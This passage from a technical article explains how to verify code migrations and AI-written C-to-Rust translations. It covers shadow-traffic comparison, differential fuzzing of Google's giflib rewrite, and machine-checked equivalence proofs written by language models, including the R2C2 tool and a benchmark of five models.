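Comparing both versions on real requests avoids much of this problem, because the old version supplies the expected result for each one. Usually, the old version answers the user while the new version handles a copy of the request, and the system records the new version's answer without sending it to anyone. In 2016, GitHub described Scientist, a library for such comparisons.

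The Messages API was harder to compare than most services because its replies contain text from a language model. If each version called Claude separately, the two texts would often differ even if the API code had no bugs. Anthropic therefore replayed one model output to both versions, so that both built their replies from the same text.

Replaying the model's recorded output removes its variation but can also hide a fault. Suppose the new version drops the last message of a conversation before passing it to the model. In real use, the model would answer without seeing that message. In the replay, both versions receive the recorded answer to the full conversation, so their replies match. A team using this method also has to compare what each version would have sent to the model.

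On a busy service, one fault can produce thousands of mismatches. Anthropic grouped the mismatches, which let its agents work on causes instead of individual requests. A group still needs checking before anyone closes it, because two replies may lack the same field for different reasons, and fixing the more common cause would leave the other in place.

Agents then reproduced the differences so they could study them away from live traffic. A good reproduction is a short request that makes the two versions disagree every time. It confirms that the difference is real, and the agent can rerun it after a repair. MatchFixAgent, by contrast, could reject a translation without a reproduction.

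A passing reproduction isn't enough to accept a repair. Anthropic's engineers rejected one fix even though it passed the local checks. A repair can pass such checks and still be too narrow. In the `max_tokens` example, an agent might add a special rule that converts text into a number for that field only. The reproduction would pass, but every other numeric field would still reject text. An engineer who knows the service might instead change how it reads all numbers, or give customers notice to stop sending text.

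Rerunning the comparison on new traffic after each repair would catch some fixes that are too narrow, because other customers' requests would still fail. It wouldn't catch a repair that gives the right answers but makes the code hard to maintain, so people still have to read each change.

### Google's rewrite of giflib

An image decoder is much easier to compare than a live service because the same file should give the same pixels every time. Google used this property when it rewrote giflib, a C library for reading and writing GIF images, in Rust, and it describes the rewrite in *Scaling Memory Safety*.

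According to a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞*, Google engineers Bastian Kersting and Max Hils had Gemini translate the C library, which has about 3,000 lines, into Rust. The translation kept the original names that other programs use to call the library, so existing C programs could use the Rust version instead.

The engineers next compared the two versions by differential testing, and Gemini repaired the translation over several rounds. The system decoded more than 30 million real GIF files and checked that the images were identical bit for bit. If those files were a random sample of the ones Google receives, and the finished version matched on all of them, then with 95% confidence, fewer than about one in ten million similar files would decode differently.

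Real files are mostly well formed, though, and an attacker would send a malformed one. The engineers therefore also used fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of unusual inputs, often by making small changes to valid ones. In differential fuzzing, both versions receive each input. In outline, the check looks like this:

```python
def check(data):
    old = decode_with_c(data)
    new = decode_with_rust(data)
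    assert old == new
```

The result should include any error as well as the pixels, because a damaged file may not produce an image. The fuzzing ran for six days and 200 million iterations, or nearly 400 a second.

It found two faults in the original C code. The decoder for LZW, GIF's compression method, mishandled an unusual case. LZW replaces repeated runs of pixels with codes, and a damaged file can contain codes that no normal encoder would write. The other fault, introduced by an earlier patch to giflib, was an out-of-bounds write, in which the program writes to memory outside the space it has reserved.

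Outside security researchers later reported the second fault, which was publicly listed as CVE-2026-26740. Google had already replaced the C library on its own servers, so the fault didn't affect them.

Fuzzing found this vulnerability, though the news report's headline credits the AI-assisted port. Fuzzing the C library with a sanitizer could have found the out-of-bounds write without any translation. A second version is more useful for finding a fault that produces a wrong image without crashing, because comparing the two versions' images reveals it.

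People still had to correct the translation. Gemini had trouble with pointers, especially in working out which part of the program owns a piece of memory and how long that memory must last. Much of the correction work was at the boundary between the Rust code and the C programs that call it. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) likewise concludes that AI translations need continuing human oversight.

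The boundary is difficult because Rust's compiler can't check what a C program does with a pointer. When a C program opens a GIF, giflib gives it a pointer to information about the image, and the Rust version has to keep that memory available until the program calls another function to close the file. If the Rust version frees the memory too early, the program may read invalid data. If it never frees the memory, the images still match while the server slowly runs out of memory, so a team also has to measure memory use over many files.

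According to 何, the Rust version runs about as fast as the C version, and Google has published it as giflib-rs. Google also removed the operating-system sandboxes that had isolated image decoding from other software, which shortened the slowest response times. Mistakes at the boundary with C can now be more harmful because there is no sandbox to limit the damage.

### Results that change from run to run

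Many programs include a timestamp or a random identifier in their output, so two correct versions never match exactly. The usual solution is to ignore those fields, but this can hide faults. For example, a comparison that ignores order numbers will miss a fault where the new version gives every order the same number. Checking that each number is present, unique and in the right format would find this fault without requiring an exact match.

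Running the old version twice and comparing the results shows which fields vary on their own. If the two runs differ on 3% of requests, a 97% match rate between the old and new versions may be as good as possible, but it could also hide a new fault in requests that already vary. Holding the clock, the random seed and the responses from other services constant removes more of the variation than ignoring fields does, and keeps those fields in the comparison. Anthropic's replay held the model's output constant in this way.

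### Actions that must not happen twice

If the old and new versions both handle a request to charge a customer's card, the customer pays twice. The new version must therefore record the charge instead of making it. The comparison should include that record, because the two versions may show the customer the same confirmation page even if the old one charges £12 and the new one would have charged £1.20.

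This requires a stand-in for the payment service that returns the same answer the real service gave the old version. A stand-in that always reports success would never test how the new version handles a declined card.

The two versions can also interfere through shared data. If both count requests towards the same usage limit, the customer reaches the limit after half as many requests, and the old version rejects requests it would normally accept. Giving the new version its own copy of the data avoids this, but the new version then has to process requests in the same order as the old one. Otherwise, when a customer changes their address and places an order a second later, the two versions might use different addresses for that order.

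None of this was necessary for decoding GIFs. If a program mixes calculations with payments or database changes, a team can separate the two and compare the calculations freely, but the separation is a change that also needs testing.

### Faults in the original

Comparing two versions can show that they differ, but not which one is right. Treating the old version as correct settles most cases quickly and is the safest rule for a live service, because users may depend on the old version's faults. But the rule can't apply to an out-of-bounds write, which nobody would want to reproduce. Someone has to decide which old faults to keep and record the exceptions, as Sameni did for the heart-recording package. Otherwise, an agent told to remove every difference may restore a fault the new version corrected.

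If the new version copies a fault from the original exactly, the comparison won't detect it. This is likely when a model translates line by line. A team that also wants to fix old faults has to look for them separately, with tests based on the specification or tools such as sanitizers.

The team also has to keep the old program available after the migration, so that they can check whether a reported bug is new or was already in the old program. If engineers keep adding features to the old version during months of comparison, those features also appear as differences, so the team needs to add each one to both versions or pause changes.

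### Inputs that nobody has sent

Live traffic contains only what users happened to send during the comparison. A comparison that runs from April to November includes no leap day and no end-of-year accounts. It may also miss rare requests that could arrive at any time. If one request in a million uses a certain feature, the chance that none of N compared requests uses it is:

**(1 − 1/1,000,000)ᴺ**

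This is about 37% after one million requests and 5% after three million. Even one such request may not be enough, because the feature might fail only for certain values.

Fuzzing adds inputs that no user has sent, but it can also miss a narrow condition. If a translation differs from the original only when a 32-bit number equals 123,456,789, two hundred million random values have less than a 5% chance of including that number. Modern fuzzers do better by tracking which parts of the code each input reaches, and an agent that reads the code could try the number. But neither can guarantee that no other such condition exists. The software-verification company Runtime Verification describes the result of differential fuzzing as "empirical confidence", whereas a proof covers every input.

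## Asking for a proof that a machine can check

If a judge must back a verdict of "equivalent" with a proof, an ordinary program can check each step, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. This also makes the model's task harder, because it has to show without gaps why the two programs always match.

### Relating two programs step by step

In 1969, the computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced a logic for statements about one program: if a certain condition holds before it runs, another holds afterwards. Relational Hoare logic, which Nick Benton published in 2004, extends this to two programs. Its statements have this form:

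**C ~ D : Φ ⇒ Φ′**

Here Φ and Φ′ are relations between the variables of program C and those of program D. The statement means that whenever the programs start in a pair of states that satisfies Φ, either both run forever or both stop in a pair of states that satisfies Φ′. To express equivalence, Φ is equality of the inputs and Φ′ is equality of the results.

These two functions add up the even numbers from 2 to 2n in different ways:

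```python
def total_a(n):
    s = 0
    i = 1
    while i <= n:
        s = s + 2 * i
        i = i + 1
    return s

def total_b(n):
    t = 0
    j = 0
    while j < n:
        j = j + 1
        t = t + j
    return 2 * t
```

For n = 3, the variables have these values each time the programs reach the top of the loop:

| Passes completed | i | s | j | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
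| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 3 | 6 |

In every row, i = j + 1 and s = 2t. Call this relation R, together with the fact that n is the same in both programs. The proof that the functions are equivalent consists of four claims:

| Parts compared | What holds before | What holds after |
|---|---|---|
| the lines before the loops | n is the same | R |
| one pass of each loop | R, and both loops continue | R |
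| the whole loops | R | R, and both loops have stopped |
| the return lines | R | the results are the same |

The claim about one pass follows from algebra. The first program adds 2i to s, and the second adds j + 1 to t. Since i = j + 1 and s = 2t, the new s is 2t + 2(j + 1), which is twice the new t. Both i and j go up by 1, so R still holds. The claim about the whole loops also requires them to stop together, which they do because i ≤ n exactly when j < n.

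R holds at the start and every pass preserves it, so it holds after any number of passes, for any n. Finding R is the hard part. Once a model has written it down, checking the claims is routine.

### Proofs written by five models

Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, tested whether models can write such proofs. They invented two small programming languages so that the models couldn't rely on familiar conventions. One replaces the usual operators with unfamiliar symbols, such as □ for addition. The other also reverses conditions, so a loop runs while its condition is false. Each language has 100 pairs of programs, and the median pair has 42 statements in total.

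Both programs in each pair are in the same language, so the study doesn't cover translation. Every pair is also equivalent, because Wang and colleagues kept only pairs already confirmed by cvc5, a solver that searches for values that make a logical formula true. The results therefore don't show how the models would handle a faulty program or a pair too difficult for the solver.

A proof is a list of steps. Each step contains the rule it uses, the earlier conclusions it depends on, any implications that must hold, and its own conclusion. If the model can't prove a claim about part of the programs, it can include the claim as an assumption.

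One checker checks that every step follows its rule and that the steps lead to the required conclusion. The solver cvc5 checks the assumptions and the implications that connect the claims. For example, if one claim ends with i = j + 1 and the next needs i > j, cvc5 checks that the first relation implies the second. Checking the assumptions alone isn't enough. Of 542 first attempts in which every assumption was true, 32 contained a false connecting implication.

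The table combines the two languages, giving 200 pairs per model. The last column covers the proofs accepted without feedback:

| Model | Right verdict, no proof required | Proof accepted, no feedback | Proof accepted, with feedback | Share of code covered by assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 100% | 94% | over 97% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 54.5% | 97.5% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 86.5% | 53% | 79.5% | 77% |
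| GPT-6-Luna | 78.5% | 40.5% | 73.5% | 94% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 40% | about 50% | 94% |

Qwen's figure with feedback is calculated by subtraction from the total. Qwen's verdicts were nearly always right, but every pair was equivalent, so a judge that always answered "equivalent" would have scored 100%.

Some failures had little to do with reasoning. Opus's first answer was malformed for 58 pairs, which accounts for most of its 91 rejected proofs. The last column shows that in 50 of its 80 accepted proofs, Qwen derived nothing about any statement and left the whole argument to cvc5.

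That matters because cvc5's checks were limited to 16-bit numbers and a limited number of passes through each loop, initially between 10 and 80. A false assumption about a loop could go undetected if the difference appeared only in later passes. A proof in which the model derives the loop's relation, as in the example above, depends much less on the number of passes.

Feedback raised the number of accepted proofs from 564 of 1,000 to 797. Of the 436 proofs that failed at first, 303 later passed, which would have brought the total to 867 if the system had kept every proof that had already passed. So 70 proofs that passed at first must have failed at the end, probably because the system prompted models to prove their assumptions and inserted the new sub-proofs before checking them.

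### Models checking their own steps

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the models could replace cvc5. In a separate request, they gave each model one assumption or connecting implication from its own proof, along with the rules of the language, and asked it to decide whether the statement was true.

The models agreed with cvc5 on 98.8% of the claims, but nearly all the claims were true. Of the 411 claims that cvc5 refuted, the models accepted 27, or 6.6%. Sumner couldn't give this kind of miss rate for the reviewers in the Bun port.

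The models caught 93% of their own false claims, which is a good result, but it helped that the review request included the language's rules, which the prompt for writing the proof had left out. A model's review can find many errors early. However, a single false claim makes a proof invalid, and a proof may contain dozens of claims, so the checker's result should determine whether a proof is accepted.

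All the programs were equivalent, so none of the 27 false claims hid a real difference between them. The 6.6% therefore doesn't measure how often different programs are wrongly judged equivalent.

### What a failed proof means

If the proof for a pair of programs passes every check, the judge can answer "equivalent", subject to the assumptions discussed below. If the proof fails a check, the programs may still be equivalent.

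Suppose a model tries to prove the two sums equivalent but leaves i = j + 1 out of R. The solver can then start from i = 5, j = 0 and s = t = 0. After one pass, s is 10 and t is 1, so s is no longer 2t, and the solver refutes the claim. But i is never 5 when j is 0 in a real run, so the proof failed because R was too weak, not because either program is wrong.

GLM-5.3 made this mistake in the study. One program multiplied a counter by a variable called `factor`, and the other multiplied it by 2. `factor` was always 2, but GLM's relation didn't include that fact, and cvc5 refuted the claim by setting `factor` to −1. Across the five models, 203 of the 1,000 attempts ended without an accepted proof. The programs were equivalent in all 203, so a judge that treated a failed proof as "not equivalent" would have been wrong each time.

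A refuted claim can also reveal a real fault. Suppose the second function's loop condition is `j < n - 1` by mistake. The two loops should continue or stop together, but the solver finds that with n = 1, i = 1 and j = 0, the first continues and the second stops. Every run with n = 1 starts with these values. Running both functions on that input gives 2 and 0, so the input is a counterexample.

Before the solver's values count against a translation, the judge therefore has to find an input that leads to them and run both programs on it. If the results differ, the verdict is "not equivalent". If the judge finds neither a proof nor an input that makes the results differ, it should give no answer. Some equivalent pairs will always get no answer, since no method can settle every case.

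### Proofs for translations from C to Rust

R2C2, the tool that found the bug with strings over four gigabytes, proves equivalence, or more exactly refinement, between programs in two languages. Kim and colleagues compile the C program and its Rust translation into LLVM IR, an intermediate language that compilers for both languages can produce. An AI agent then writes a proof in Rocq, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. The agent can't change the statement it has to prove, and R2C2 rejects proofs that skip a step or add an axiom.

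The proof has to relate data that the two languages store differently. A C program may keep numbers in a plain array, while the Rust version uses a `Vec`, which also records its length and capacity. R2C2 describes both as a list and requires the two lists to match.

For example, one C function sorts a list and compares each item with the one before it to find duplicates. The Rust translation does the comparison in one line, `s.windows(2).any(|w| w[0] == w[1])`, which looks at each pair of neighbouring items. Both compile to loops. The relation between the loops is that both lists have the same sorted contents and that when the C loop is at position i, the Rust pair starts at i − 1.

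With GPT-6.1-Sol writing the proofs, R2C2 proved 486 of 519 translations correct. VERT approved 158 of the same translations, and RustAssure, a tool from 2025, approved 147, even though both check only some inputs and a limited number of loop passes. R2C2 took 23 minutes and cost $2.91 on average. The most expensive case, with three nested loops, took over five and a half hours and cost $44.

These programs are tiny, however, averaging 13 lines, with a maximum of 154. Kim and colleagues also tried a small real library, the 312-line reference code for the QOI image format. R2C2 proved both of the library's public functions correct, taking 12.6 hours for the one that reads images and 7 hours for the one that writes them.

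Giflib, which Google compared by testing, is about ten times as long. At the same rate per line, proving its translation correct would take about eight days of agent time, but the time could well grow faster than the code. R2C2 also lacks features that many larger programs need. It doesn't support recursive structures such as linked lists, and it models only a few file operations. A correct translation that reads a file in one call instead of several would fail, because R2C2 requires the calls to match.

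Another approach is to choose programs that are suited to formal proof. *Heimdall* accepts a translated Linux kernel program only if it passes a formal equivalence check. Linux already restricts these programs so that it can check them before they run, which probably makes equivalence easier to prove. Most other systems that translate C into Rust rely on tests.

Proofs about a single program have reached a much larger scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that specified parts of the libraries don't crash or misuse memory on inputs under 64 MB. Such a proof would be useful for a translated library, but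 it wouldn't show that the library matches its source, since an image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would meet the same conditions.

### What a checked proof still assumes

A proof is about a mathematical description of the programs, and that description can be wrong. The proof for the two sums assumes that integers have no upper limit, which is true in Python, but in a Rust release build, 32-bit integers wrap around. If n is 2,147,483,647, the largest 32-bit integer, i can never exceed n, so the first loop runs forever, while the second stops when j reaches n. The step "i ≤ n exactly when j < n" therefore fails. A checker that treated Rust's integers as unlimited would still accept the proof.

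R2C2's guarantee depends on its descriptions of LLVM IR and of 25 C and 49 Rust library functions being correct. It also depends on both compilers being correct, because users run the compiled program, not the LLVM IR in the proof. A mistake in any of these could allow a faulty translation to be proved correct.

The descriptions can also leave out inputs. R2C2 treats a string as a list of ASCII characters. Suppose a C function returns the number of bytes in a string, and its translation uses `s.chars().count()`. The two agree on all ASCII text, so R2C2 could prove the translation correct, even though "café" gives 5 in C and 4 in Rust. The proof would be valid for D as R2C2 defines it, but that D is too small for most software that handles names.

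A proof also covers only the results that its final statement compares. If that statement compares only the return values, the translation could write the wrong data to a file and still pass.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as AI makes proofs easier to write, the hard part becomes describing the software and stating what to prove. Reviewers can therefore leave the proof steps to the checker, but they have to read the final statement, the permitted inputs and the descriptions of library functions, especially if an LLM wrote those too. The paper also points out that a formal model can serve as a reference for fuzzing. For example, a team could run the description of `len` and the real `len` on the same strings, including "café", and fix any difference before relying on the proof.
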